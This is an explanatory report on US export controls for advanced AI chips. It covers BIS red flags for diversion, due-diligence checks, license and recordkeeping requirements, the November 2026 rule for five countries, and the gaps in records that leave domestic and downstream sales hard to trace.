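5. The seller does not know the final delivery or installation address, or cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
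6. The consignee is in a business that would not normally need many AI chips, such as a mail center or a freight forwarder.
7. The customer's address is the same as, or similar to, that of a party on the government lists.
8. The supposed end user has no distinct premises of its own, only something like a virtual office or a law firm's address.
9. The purchaser's address is in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 for which the chips need a license.
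10. The data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
11. A customer that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The first two red flags, that a customer was founded after October 2022 or has bought far more chips since then, describe a large part of the market, including many honest AI companies. A distributor that treated either one as strong evidence would suspect most of its customers.

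Some invented numbers show how much the red flags can differ in weight. Suppose 1% of orders are for diversion. The customer has no purchases before October 2022 in 90% of these orders and in 60% of honest ones. The installation address is missing in 60% of the diversion orders and 5% of the honest ones. The distributor can update its estimate with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (share of diversion orders with the red flag ÷ share of honest orders with it)

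The initial odds of diversion are 1 to 99. A lack of earlier purchases multiplies these odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 1% to only about 1.5%. A missing installation address alone multiplies them by 12, which raises the probability to about 11%. That is hardly a "high probability", but it is a good reason to ask for the address. If the buyer refuses, the distributor should become more suspicious.

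The general guidance requires a seller to investigate only if there are red flags. This rule is much stricter in practice for AI chips, because several of the AI red flags consist of missing information. Not knowing where the servers will run or who owns the buyer is a red flag, so a seller can hardly avoid asking.

### Incorporation dates, owners and large data centers

BIS paired the red flags with seven recommended checks. They are meant for new customers and companies that rent out computing power, especially outside a group of close US trading partners. The seller should:

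- check when the customer was incorporated, and in particular whether this was after October 2022
- find out who owns the customer, and whether it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country
- compare the order with the customer's line of business
- tell the customer which countries the chips need a license for
- obtain an end-user statement that names all parties and rules out military-intelligence and weapons uses
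- ask the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers
- assess whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

The incorporation date is easy to look up but proves little, for the same reason as the lack of earlier purchases. Ownership directly affects whether the sale needs a license. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises both resellers and exporters to research the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. To check the installation address, BIS recommends that suppliers visit the data center or have an independent auditor confirm its answers. None of the other recommendations involves a site visit.

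A ten-megawatt site could power about 980 of Nvidia's eight-GPU H200 servers, which draw up to 10.2 kilowatts each, or some 7,800 GPUs in all, before any allowance for cooling. BIS wants extra scrutiny at this size because the operator could let Chinese companies train AI models there. A sale to such an operator may need a license under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) if the seller knows that the models will serve military-intelligence or weapons purposes.

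According to Morrison Foerster, the new control on remote use, in effect since November 2026, applies when a data center gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200 server has about 127,000 TPP, so 95 of them exceed that threshold while drawing about 1 megawatt. A distributor that questioned only data centers above 10 megawatts would miss many sites the control can cover.

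The May 2025 guidance is not a regulation, so a distributor does not violate the EAR merely by failing to look up an incorporation date. But Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that ignoring a red flag may be evidence that a company had "reason to know" of a violation. The guidance therefore matters most after something has gone wrong, when BIS can check whether the seller followed it.

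In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses stronger language, describing the "robust due diligence" it expects of chip exporters as a requirement. But the control on remote use still depends on what the seller knew at the time of the sale, so here too a skipped check will probably matter mainly as evidence of that knowledge.

### One order and its file

In December 2026, a hypothetical company in Manila orders 40 servers from the distributor in Singapore, each with eight H200s. The Philippines is not one of the countries for which the chips automatically need a license, so whether this order needs one depends on who controls the buyer and how it will use the chips. Screening finds no match. The buyer signs a statement that it will use the servers itself for AI research and will not resell them, but gives the installation address as "to be confirmed".

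An employee at the distributor finds that the company was founded in March 2024 and that its registered address is a virtual office. The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder. Together with the missing installation address and the lack of purchases before October 2022, these facts match four of BIS's red flags. Each could have an innocent explanation. A young company may have no office because its staff work from home, and a freight forwarder may store servers until a data center is ready.

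The distributor asks where the servers will run and who the buyer's ultimate parent is. The buyer names a data center outside Manila. The distributor looks up the operator's number instead of using the one the buyer supplied, and the operator confirms in writing that the buyer rents space there with 100 kilowatts of power. The 40 servers would need about 400 kilowatts. The company register lists a Hong Kong holding company as the buyer's sole shareholder, and the buyer refuses to say who owns the holding company.

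US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the sale needs a license if the holding company is the ultimate parent and has its headquarters there. If somebody else controls the holding company, the distributor does not know who. The distributor could apply for a license and give BIS everything it has found, but BIS normally refuses licenses for buyers outside China that have a Chinese parent, so the distributor turns down the order.

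| | File before the inquiry | File after the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| User | A company in Manila | The same company, with a Hong Kong shareholder whose owner is unknown |
| Site | "To be confirmed" | A named data center with power for about a quarter of the servers |
| Purpose | AI research | AI research, with no further evidence |
| Promise not to resell | Signed | Signed, but hard to reconcile with the lack of power |
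| Decision | None | Refused, with the date, the reasons and the name of the person who decided |

The file also contains the screening log, the register extract, the operator's letter and the correspondence. It is now a much better record of the buyer than the original statement, but it concerns a sale that never happened. The "Know Your Customer" guidance allows a seller to decline a sale without telling BIS. If the same company approaches another distributor, that distributor will have to discover the problems itself.

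If the operator had confirmed 500 kilowatts and the register had led to a parent company in Manila, the distributor could reasonably have shipped the servers. Its file would have held good evidence about the company and the site, but only the buyer's word about how the servers would be used after delivery.

### What an H200 license application must contain

BIS asks for much more when an American exporter applies to sell H200s or similar chips to China. The January 2026 rule that opened these sales to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026) requires a long certification, part of which protects American supply. For example, the applicant must show that the total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received for domestic use.

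The remaining requirements concern the recipient. The applicant must certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will have remote access. It must obtain a description of how the ultimate consignee checks its own customers and pass it on to BIS. It must also describe the consignee's physical security.

If the consignee will rent out the computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and those elsewhere whose parent company is in one of these places. The applicant must also verify that the consignee will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees.

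An independent laboratory in the United States must test all or a sample of the chips in every shipment before the shipment leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the application.

The laboratory gives BIS independent evidence about the chips, but information about the people who will use them comes from the consignee through the applicant. Under the rule, BIS will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not require an independent auditor to inspect the data center or compare the list of remote users with the data center's accounts.

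A license application can give BIS much more information than an ordinary end-user statement. It may list companies that never handle the hardware, and BIS receives it before the chips ship. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the applicant must promptly report any material change in the facts, even after BIS grants the license. A licensed sale to a data center in Shanghai could therefore produce a fuller record of users than an unlicensed sale to one in Manila.

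This route is only for exports from the United States, so the distributor in Singapore cannot use it. BIS still normally refuses applications to reexport the same chips to China.

### Customers of customers

Sellers can object that they cannot police their customers' customers. The distributor in Singapore has no contract with the hospital group and no right to enter its data center. The reseller may also have a good commercial reason to withhold the hospital's name, since the distributor could approach the hospital directly next time. Each further sale adds another company that the first seller has never dealt with.

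BIS's suggested statement partly addresses resale. A customer that plans to resell the chips should give the next buyer's name and address, and the end user's name if known. It should also promise to comply with the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to its own customers, who should pass them on in turn. The distributor thus has to ask about the next sale and obtain a promise about later ones, but BIS does not tell it to track the server for years.

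The objection is convincing about later events. A distributor can't prevent a hospital from selling a server two years after delivery, and if it had no reason for suspicion at the time, it normally lacks the knowledge on which the end-use controls depend. The objection is much weaker as a reason not to ask at all. The reseller often knows who ordered the server and can easily write down the name. If the reseller wants to protect its customer list, it could agree with the distributor that the compliance department will not share the name with the sales staff.

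This duty is still harder for small distributors to meet. A large distributor can hire people to read foreign company registers, while a small one may have a single employee who handles all its exports. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) says that BIS is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the burden on companies manageable.

Sales for stock are a harder problem, because the reseller may honestly have no customer yet. BIS's suggested statement allows for this by letting the buyer declare that the chips are for stock and estimate how likely it is to reexport them or sell them within the country. But BIS's general list of red flags also includes orders whose final owner or user is uncertain, and it mentions AI chips as a product for which the seller would typically know the user.

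A cautious distributor could refuse to sell restricted GPUs for stock, or require the reseller to report each later buyer before handing over a server. The suggested statement includes no such report, so the distributor's file may permanently list "stock" as the use, even after the reseller has obtained a full statement from the hospital group.

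## Which records are kept, for how long, and who can see them

The hospital group's statement is useful to an investigator only if the reseller in Malaysia still has it and has to hand it over. Part 762 of the EAR lists the records companies must keep, requires them to be kept for five years and gives US officials a right to inspect them. But it applies to records that a company has "made or obtained", and seldom requires a company to create any. A distributor that never asked for the end user's name does not break Part 762 by having no name on file, though it may have ignored a red flag.

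### Which sales and companies Part 762 covers

*Recordkeeping*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2021 edition of Part 762, covers exports from the United States and any known reexport or diversion of the exported goods. It also covers every other transaction subject to the EAR, including the shipment of a server from a factory in Taiwan directly to Singapore.

Negotiations count too, except for a preliminary inquiry that the seller turns down. That exception does not apply if a reasonably prudent exporter would expect the proposed deal to lead to a violation. The distributor in Singapore exchanged questions and documents with the company in Manila before it refused the order for 40 servers, so this was probably more than a preliminary inquiry. If Part 762 applies to the distributor, it must keep its file on the refused order. BIS could use such files to learn, for example, that the same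 buyer had approached five distributors, but it would have to know which distributors to ask.

Part 762 does not always clearly apply to a foreign distributor. Anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction, including freight forwarders and other agents, must keep records. So must anyone, in the United States or abroad, who has to keep records under another provision of the EAR. The server maker in Texas clearly has this duty. The distributor in Singapore has it if, for example, it reexports the server under a US license that requires records. Its duty is more open to dispute if it sells from its own stock without a license.

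### What a seller must keep and what it may discard

The required records include contracts, correspondence, memoranda, notes, invitations to bid, books of account and other financial records. They also include export control documents, such as licenses and the signed statements that support an application. A company that submits these documents through BIS's online licensing system does not have to keep its own copies.

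A catch-all item extends the requirement to any other record about a covered transaction. A seller may have no duty to obtain an end-user statement or save a screening log, but once it has them, it must keep them. It must also keep a chat message in which a salesperson mentions that the servers will go on to Shenzhen.

BIS exempts 36 types of document from the recordkeeping requirements in Part 762. Most are routine office papers, such as check requests, commission worksheets and sales summaries, but the list also includes inspection and warranty certificates, which could be valuable to an investigator. A warranty certificate may give a machine's serial number, and the manufacturer may first hear from the real user when something breaks. Many companies presumably keep warranty data for their own purposes, but they don't have to keep the certificates.

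The seller can keep originals or copies. A copying system must reproduce every mark on the original, including any on the back, and must log who made any later change and when. If the seller stores digital images, it must be able to find all records of a transaction by the name of a party, a country or a document reference number. The images don't have to be searchable by product.

Part 762 does not require a common layout or set of data fields. One distributor can comply with a folder of scanned invoices and another with a database, so an official who wants to combine their records has to work out which entries refer to the same server.

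### Five years from the latest event

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention*, the section of Part 762 that sets the time limit, a company must keep its records for five years from the latest of these events:

- the export of the item from the United States
- any known reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of the item
- any other termination of the transaction, in writing or by other means.

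A further starting date applies to requests to join foreign boycotts, which rarely matter in GPU sales.

The following invented timeline applies the rule to the server maker in Texas:

| Date | Event | The maker must keep its file until |
|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2025 | The maker exports the server to Singapore | March 10, 2030 |
| April 30, 2025 | The distributor pays the last invoice, which ends the transaction | April 30, 2030 |
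| June 2, 2025 | The distributor reexports the server to Malaysia and tells the maker | June 2, 2030 |
| January 20, 2028 | Someone diverts the server to Shenzhen, and the maker finds out a month later | January 20, 2033 |

The last row assumes that the five years run from the diversion itself. A cautious company would count from the day it found out.

The word "known" affects how long the maker must keep its file. If the maker never hears about Shenzhen, it can discard the file in June 2030. If the distributor had not mentioned Malaysia either, the date would be April 30. The rule therefore lets the seller that knows least about its goods discard its records first. If BIS discovers the diversion in 2031, the maker may already have legally discarded its file.

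If BIS or any other government agency asks for a record before the company has destroyed it, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. This applies even after the five-year retention period ends.

Two other sets of rules require sellers to keep records. One is from the Census Bureau, which collects data on US exports. CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* is a February 2026 copy of that regulation. The other is from OFAC, in Part 501 of its sanctions regulations.

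| Rule | Period | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Part 762 of the EAR | 5 years | The latest of the export, a known later movement or another end of the transaction |
| Census Bureau | 5 years | The date of export |
| OFAC | 10 years | The date of the transaction |

The Census retention period for the imaginary server ends on March 10, 2030, regardless of what the maker learns later. This rarely shortens how long records must be kept, because any longer period set by another agency applies instead.

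OFAC extended its record-keeping period from five years to ten in March 2025, after Congress gave the government ten years to bring sanctions cases. The rule covers only transactions subject to sanctions regulations, so it does not apply to an ordinary sale to Malaysia. But a seller may not know that a Malaysian buyer is a front for a company in Iran, in which case the ten-year requirement may apply. The safest policy is to keep all records for ten years, which costs little when they are electronic.

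### The government's own copy

For most exports from the United States, the seller or its agent must file Electronic Export Information (EEI) in the Automated Export System, a government database, before the goods leave. Filing is generally required if the shipment needs a license or if the goods under one tariff code are worth more than $2,500, which is far less than the price of a single GPU server.

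| Subject | What the filing holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The US exporter's name, address and tax number | The seller's screening log and end-user statement |
| Buyer | The ultimate consignee's name, address and type, and any intermediate consignee | A separate entry for the end user, and the buyer's owner or headquarters |
| Goods | Tariff code, description, quantity, value and weight, and the ECCN where required | The serial number of each server or GPU |
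| Permission | The license number, or a code for the reason no license is needed | The evidence behind that reason |
| Route | Date, port, carrier and country of destination | The installation address and any later resale |

The filer must classify the ultimate consignee as a "direct consumer", "government entity", "reseller", or "other/unknown". In the example, the distributor in Singapore would be the ultimate consignee, and its type would be "reseller". An official who searches the database can therefore see that someone else will probably use the server, but not who that will be.

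The government already has this filing for every US exporter, in one format, so BIS can search for all shipments to an address in Singapore without contacting any company. But the information comes from the seller, and at GlobalFoundries one employee's mistake led to 74 inaccurate filings. The database also stops at the first foreign consignee because it records only exports from the United States, so the distributor's shipment to Malaysia does not appear in it.

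According to CustomsMobile, the US exporter and its agent may not disclose a filing to a foreign person or government, even to a foreign company that is a party to the sale. The reseller in Malaysia therefore cannot get the Texan maker's filing to confirm where its server came from. Although the government has a copy of the filing, the exporter must still keep the documents behind it for five years.

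### Serial numbers

Neither the 2021 edition of Part 762 nor the export filing requires the seller of a GPU server to record the server's serial number. The seller may well record it anyway, for example on an invoice or packing list, and must then keep that document. But a packing list that says only "8 servers" is also acceptable.

Part 762 is stricter for some other goods. An exporter of certain firearms must keep a record of each gun's serial number, make, model and caliber. Part 762 exempts warranty certificates from its recordkeeping requirements, but not certificates for those firearms that go to an address abroad. BIS added these provisions in January 2020, when it took over control of many gun exports from the State Department. The export filing also has a field for a used vehicle's identification number, so a used car leaving the United States can be easier to identify in government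 data than a server worth several hundred thousand dollars.

Part 743 of the EAR, as BIS published it in April 2026, also sets a precedent for computers. It requires exporters who ship certain high-performance computers to a specified group of countries to report the end user's name and address and the machines' model and serial numbers. The rule measures computing power by calculations with 64-bit numbers, an older measure than the one in the AI chip controls. It may apply to some GPU servers, depending on their classification and destination, but it is not a general requirement for AI hardware.

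An old provision on Libya is the closest Part 762 comes to tracking goods over their whole life. Anyone who exports controlled goods there under a specific OFAC license must record where in Libya the goods are meant to be used and who else may have temporary access to them. They must also record the date when the goods are used up, destroyed, sent to a third country or returned to the United States. The provision depends on a list of controls from April 2004 and matters little in practice for GPUs, but it shows that BIS has been willing to ask exporters for this kind of record.

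Recording serial numbers for servers adds little work, because the manufacturer already assigns one to each machine for warranty and repair, and the seller mostly has to copy a list into the file. Chip sellers could object more strongly to tracking the GPUs inside, especially when a shipment contains thousands of parts, because a technician can replace a GPU without telling the original seller. The list of server serial numbers would then still be correct even though some of the GPUs had gone somewhere else.

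### How officials get a company's records

BIS usually begins by asking a company for its records. Under Part 762, companies in the United States may have to make their records available for inspection and copying, free of charge. If a company does not cooperate, BIS's Office of Export Enforcement can issue a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or testify. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors can also use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants.

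A company that stores its records electronically must provide the equipment to read them and, if necessary, staff who know the system. This matters because an investigator can hardly use 200,000 scanned pages without an index.

The Census rule also lets the Census Bureau, BIS, customs officers and immigration and customs investigators request invoices, orders, packing lists and correspondence about an export during the five-year retention period. They can ask the carrier and the freight forwarder as well as the seller, which is useful if the seller's records are incomplete or false. A front buyer may forge an invoice, but the airline would still have its own record of where the boxes went.

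Companies abroad that must keep records under the EAR also have to produce them on request, but the EAR's paragraph on foreign companies mentions neither subpoenas nor courts. If the distributor in Singapore refuses, BIS cannot simply send an officer to collect the file. It can ask the Singaporean authorities for help, or put the distributor on the Entity List, which would probably end its business in American chips. That threat is much weaker against a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name than against a large distributor with a reputation to protect. Local law can also prevent a company from handing over records. China's Data Security Law, for instance, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

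No rule requires companies to send their files to a common archive, so BIS normally has to request them one seller at a time. Suppose it needs the files of the server maker, the distributor and the reseller, and each has an 80% chance of being both complete and obtainable. If these chances are independent, the probability of getting all three is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

With five sellers it would be about 33%. The percentages are invented, and the real chances are probably worse further down the chain, where the companies are smaller and harder to reach. BIS also has to work down the chain in order, since it may learn the reseller's name only from the distributor's file.

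### The license requirement for five countries

For sales in Southeast Asia and Brazil, this changed considerably in November 2026. The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The same rule contains the control on remote use. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which is an unusual arrangement.

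Unless an exclusion or exception applies, the imaginary server now needs a license to go from Texas to Singapore, to go on to Malaysia, and to pass from the reseller to the hospital group. One application can name several parties, so the three transfers may not need separate applications. BIS decides case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

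The main effect on the records is that BIS receives information before the sale. The hospital's name might previously have existed only in the reseller's file, but now somebody has to give it to BIS before the reseller can lawfully deliver the server. This should also make sales for stock harder, because a distributor with no customer yet has little evidence of the end use to offer BIS.

According to EconoTimes, Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. An honest reseller that sends servers onward from Malaysia may therefore leave records with two governments. Differences between those records could point to a diversion, but only if the governments compared their data.

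### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply when the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. This exclusion is conditional on reporting. Morrison Foerster explains that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report, so the duty can also fall on a foreign seller.

The rule's summary mentions "certain reporting requirements" without listing the fields. The rule amends Part 762 and Part 743, which covers the older reports on high-performance computers, but some of these changes may only remove remnants of the AI Diffusion Rule. If the new reports follow the older ones, they will include the end user and serial numbers. They will add much less to what an ordinary export filing already holds if they contain only the buyer's name, the quantity and a statement about the buyer's headquarters.

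Even a short report would fill an important gap. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan ships 1,000 servers directly to an American cloud company's data center in Johor, Malaysia. There is no US export filing because the servers never enter the United States. To use the exclusion, the Taiwanese company now has to report to BIS, which would otherwise have had to request the sales file.

Three sales by that server maker show how uneven the coverage is:

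| Buyer | Location of the servers | What BIS receives without asking for the seller's file |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an American cloud company | Johor, Malaysia | A report, if the seller uses the exclusion |
| Malaysian hospital group | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | A license application |
| Philippine research company with a Philippine parent | Manila, Philippines | Normally nothing |

Together, the reports and license applications could give BIS something close to a central register of lawful sales in the five countries. Those records are otherwise scattered among private companies. BIS could add up the chips each buyer had received from different sellers and notice if the total was far too large for the buyer's data center. No distributor can do this, because each sees only its own orders.

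The reports would be useful even though the large American cloud companies they cover are probably among the buyers least likely to divert chips. A front buyer might pretend to have an American parent to avoid needing a license, and BIS could check the reported claim against company registers. The reports would be less useful against smugglers, who will neither apply for a license nor file a report.

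The new requirement falls far short of proposals for a chip registry, which would have to follow each device from one owner to the next. It does not cover most of the world, and each report or application concerns a transaction. BIS could add countries, and the reporting terms may also change, since it is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. But adding countries would not keep the entries up to date. If the data center in Johor later sells ten old servers to a broker without a license, BIS's records will still list the data center as their user.

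## Sales that create no export record

If the server maker in Texas sells its eight-GPU server to a company in Ohio instead of a distributor in Singapore, it normally needs no license, end-user statement or export filing. Part 762 generally does not require it to keep records of the sale either.

### What a domestic seller has to do

A sale within the United States does not trigger the license requirement, even if the buyer's parent company is Chinese. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies the rule on buyers with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country to "all destinations outside the United States". A Chinese company's subsidiary in California can therefore buy H200s without a license. The subsidiary would need a license to send them abroad, but the seller is normally not responsible for that shipment unless it knew of the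 plan.

The EAR forbid anyone to go ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A seller in Texas therefore may not sell a server to a buyer in Ohio if it knows that the buyer will export it illegally. The seller also can't ignore obvious hints. BIS's general list of red flags includes a buyer who, when questioned, is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export. But the seller has no general duty to ask about this unless something else already looks wrong.

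Treasury sanctions also apply inside the United States, so a domestic seller still has a reason to screen its customers.

The invoice for a domestic sale usually records the buyer's name, the billing and delivery addresses, the model, the quantity, the price and the date. Some sellers add serial numbers. The payment may identify a bank account, and a business that receives more than $10,000 in cash generally has to report the payer to the federal government. A buyer that plans to resell the goods may give the seller a resale certificate to avoid paying state sales tax. That certificate is often the only document in the sale that indicates what the buyer plans to do with the goods.

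The invoice can be good evidence of who first bought the server. It does not show the buyer's parent company or the purpose of the purchase, and the delivery address may be a warehouse. How long the seller keeps the invoice depends mostly on tax rules and habit. Sellers generally have to keep federal tax records for three years, compared with five for export records.

Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the cap on H200 shipments to China and Macau depends on domestic sales. BIS can therefore learn an applicant's total domestic sales, but the cap does not depend on who the buyers were.

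### Gaming and workstation cards

Ordinary computer shops sell some restricted GPUs. TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* reports that when BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023, Nvidia's list of products that needed a license included the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card. Wccftech's *US Adds Even More NVIDIA GPUs To China Ban List* also named two workstation cards, the RTX 6000 Ada and the RTX A6000. Designers, engineers and film studios use such cards in desktop computers.

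Nvidia advertises its newer cards by their speed at 4 bits with sparsity, the shortcut that BIS does not count. A seller can halve the advertised number and multiply it by four. For the RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025:

TPP = (3,352 ÷ 2) × 4 = 6,704

The table gives results for several cards. The values for the RTX 4090 and the L4 come from two Tom's Hardware articles, *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* and *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The others follow from Nvidia's advertised speeds.

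| Card | Market | TPP | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | No |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,750 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,286 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition | Workstations | About 8,000 | Yes |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,936 | Yes |

The L4 has the lowest TPP in the table, but the controls cover it. Its chip measures only 294 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.6, above the threshold of 5.92. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with the same type of chip, also has a TPP well below 4,800, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia could sell it to China freely. The controls treat the two cards differently because Nvidia designed and marketed the L4 for data centers.

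A card is a data center product if it is either designed or marketed for data centers. The main evidence is the maker's material, such as the data sheet. For cards with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, this test can decide whether the controls apply. At 4,800 or more, it decides whether the seller can use the license exceptions for gaming and workstation cards.

The test depends on the product, not on how a particular buyer uses it. If a company builds a data center out of RTX 5090 gaming cards, the RTX 5090 still does not count as a data center product. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in a Workstation Edition and a Server Edition, both with the same type of chip. The Server Edition is for data centers, so a seller needs the full product name to know which rules apply. An invoice that lists only "RTX PRO 6000" does not show which edition was sold.

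### The exceptions for these cards

A license exception lets a company ship without a license under certain conditions. Two exceptions matter most for gaming and workstation cards above the threshold. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers exports and reexports to Macau, the D:5 countries, and companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers other buyers elsewhere, and transfers within Macau and the D:5 countries.

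The seller must have a written purchase order for both, except for commercial samples. NAC also requires it to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. According to BIS, the notice must include:

- the card's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth
- a data sheet or similar document on how the maker designed and marketed it
- the end user's NAC and license approvals from the past 12 months
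- whether the card will be part of a computing cluster and, if so, the cluster's total TPP and who will use it.

BIS can respond that the sale needs a license. If BIS accepts the notice, it issues a confirmation number, which the exporter puts in its export filing. One notice can cover several shipments to the same end user, up to the quantity and value listed in the notice.

License exception ACA does not require exporters to notify the government. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* gives these exports a separate code in the government's export database, so officials can count the filed shipments that used the code. The purchase order identifies the buyer, but the exception does not require the order to name the person who will use the card.

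A workstation card for an engineering firm in Shanghai can leave a fuller government record than eight H200s sold in Dallas, because BIS learns about the firm before the card can ship, even if it then refuses the license exception.

License exceptions NAC and ACA probably remain in force. The November 2026 rule removed several license exceptions along with the AI Diffusion Rule, but these two are older, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions no change to them. If ACA is still in force, it has become more important, because cards above the threshold now need a license for Malaysia and four other countries. Read literally, ACA would require even a shop in Kuala Lumpur to get a written purchase order before selling an RTX 5090 to a student, because the sale is an in-country transfer.

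Apart from one narrow case, neither exception overrides the end-user and end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR, which include the Entity List and the new control on remote use. The remote-use control applies at 12 million TPP. Gaming cards count toward that threshold, and about 1,790 RTX 5090s would exceed it.

Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS kept a third exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Before November, BIS's *Part 740* let private companies abroad receive eligible items for development, production or storage before delivery to the final user, as long as the eventual customers were outside Macau and the D:5 countries. If that wording still applies, it could help a Singapore distributor hold cards in stock, and the cards could then cross a border before anyone knows who will use them.

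### Exports that need no license

Suppose the server maker in Texas sells the same server to a German engineering firm with a German parent. Exporting these chips to Germany does not automatically require a license, so the maker can ship the server without a license, an exception or an end-user statement if it knows of no forbidden user or use.

The maker must still keep its records for five years and file export information that names the German firm. The invoice must normally include a warning that the goods may go only to the stated country and recipient unless US rules allow otherwise. The maker does not have to write down how it checked that the firm's parent is German, so its records may contain no evidence of this.

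Sales of cheaper cards can leave much less of a record. Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 at $999, below the $2,500 filing threshold, so a shop could normally mail one to Germany without an export filing, though it would still have to keep its invoice.

Exports to Canada are the closest to domestic sales. Most goods that stay there need no export filing, because the United States uses Canadian import data for its trade statistics. The March 2020 text of BIS's *EAR Part 762* also has a separate provision for exports to Canada, which applies if someone in a third country appears to have an interest in the goods or if the goods seem likely to move on to another country. A Canadian company with a Chinese parent still needs a license for restricted GPUs.

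### A second sale

A wholesaler in Texas sells 20 RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards to an animation studio in Oregon. Two years later the studio buys new hardware and sells the old cards through an online marketplace to a Nevada computer shop that has three employees and no compliance staff. The shop sells the cards one at a time. One customer pays in cash and gives only a first name.

| Seller | Likely record | What the seller doesn't know |
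|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Invoice, perhaps with serial numbers | That the studio has sold the cards |
| Studio | Marketplace account, bank payment | Who buys from the shop |
| Shop | A receipt for one card, with a first name | Who the customer is and where the card is going |

If officials later find that card abroad, they may be able to trace its serial number through the manufacturer to the wholesaler and then to the studio. The studio can probably name the shop if it still has its marketplace records. The search may well end there. All three sellers could have acted lawfully, and none of them had to collect the name of the shop's customer.

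If a customer in Munich orders a card by email, the shop becomes an exporter when it ships the card. It has to establish that the controls cover the card, that shipping it to Germany requires no license, and that the buyer has no parent company in a D:5 country. The EAR do not exempt small companies from these duties, but the shop's owner may never have heard of an ECCN. The wholesaler probably knew the card's ECCN, but the studio had little reason to pass it on.

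### One thousand cards

Suppose sellers in the United States sell 1,000 restricted GPUs in a year, 700 at home and 300 abroad with accurate end-user statements. Of the 300 exported, 30 are later transferred to someone else without the seller's knowledge. The export files would leave out the 700 domestic sales and the 30 later transfers.

| Cards | Number | User named in the seller's export file |
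|---|---|---|
| Exported and still with the declared user | 270 | The true final user |
| Exported and later moved on | 30 | An earlier user |
| Sold at home | 700 | No export file |

The files contain the name of the true final user for 270 cards, which is 90% of the exports but only 27% of all the cards. An official reading the 300 files also can't tell which 30 are out of date. Even if exporters prevented every later transfer, the figure would rise only to 300 cards, or 30% of the total, which is the most that improving the export files alone could achieve.

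Domestic invoices contain some of the missing information. If 80% of the cards sold domestically are still with their first buyers, the invoices identify the current owner of another 560 cards, for a total of 830. But those invoices are scattered among many sellers, who can usually discard them earlier.

Suppose also that buyers smuggle 35 of the 700 domestic cards out of the country. With the 30 exported cards that later went to other users, that makes 65 cards abroad whose users do not appear in any export file. Officials have a file on an earlier foreign user for each of the 30, but for the 35 they may have only an invoice for what looked like an ordinary domestic purchase. These proportions are invented, and a larger share of exports would make the files look more complete.

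### Whether to cover domestic sales

Cost is one reason to leave domestic trade alone. BIS says it wants to minimize the regulatory burden on exporters, and a domestic requirement would extend that burden to companies that never export anything. The size of the burden depends on the product. If the 700 domestic cards are H200s in eight-GPU servers, they fill about 88 machines, bought by perhaps five companies. Five end-user statements would cost almost nothing compared with the hardware. If the 700 are RTX 5090s, sellers might need more than 600 statements, mostly from gamers.

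The large number of buyers is also the best argument against checking gaming card sales. Hardly any of the buyers would be smugglers, so most alarms would be false, as with name screening.

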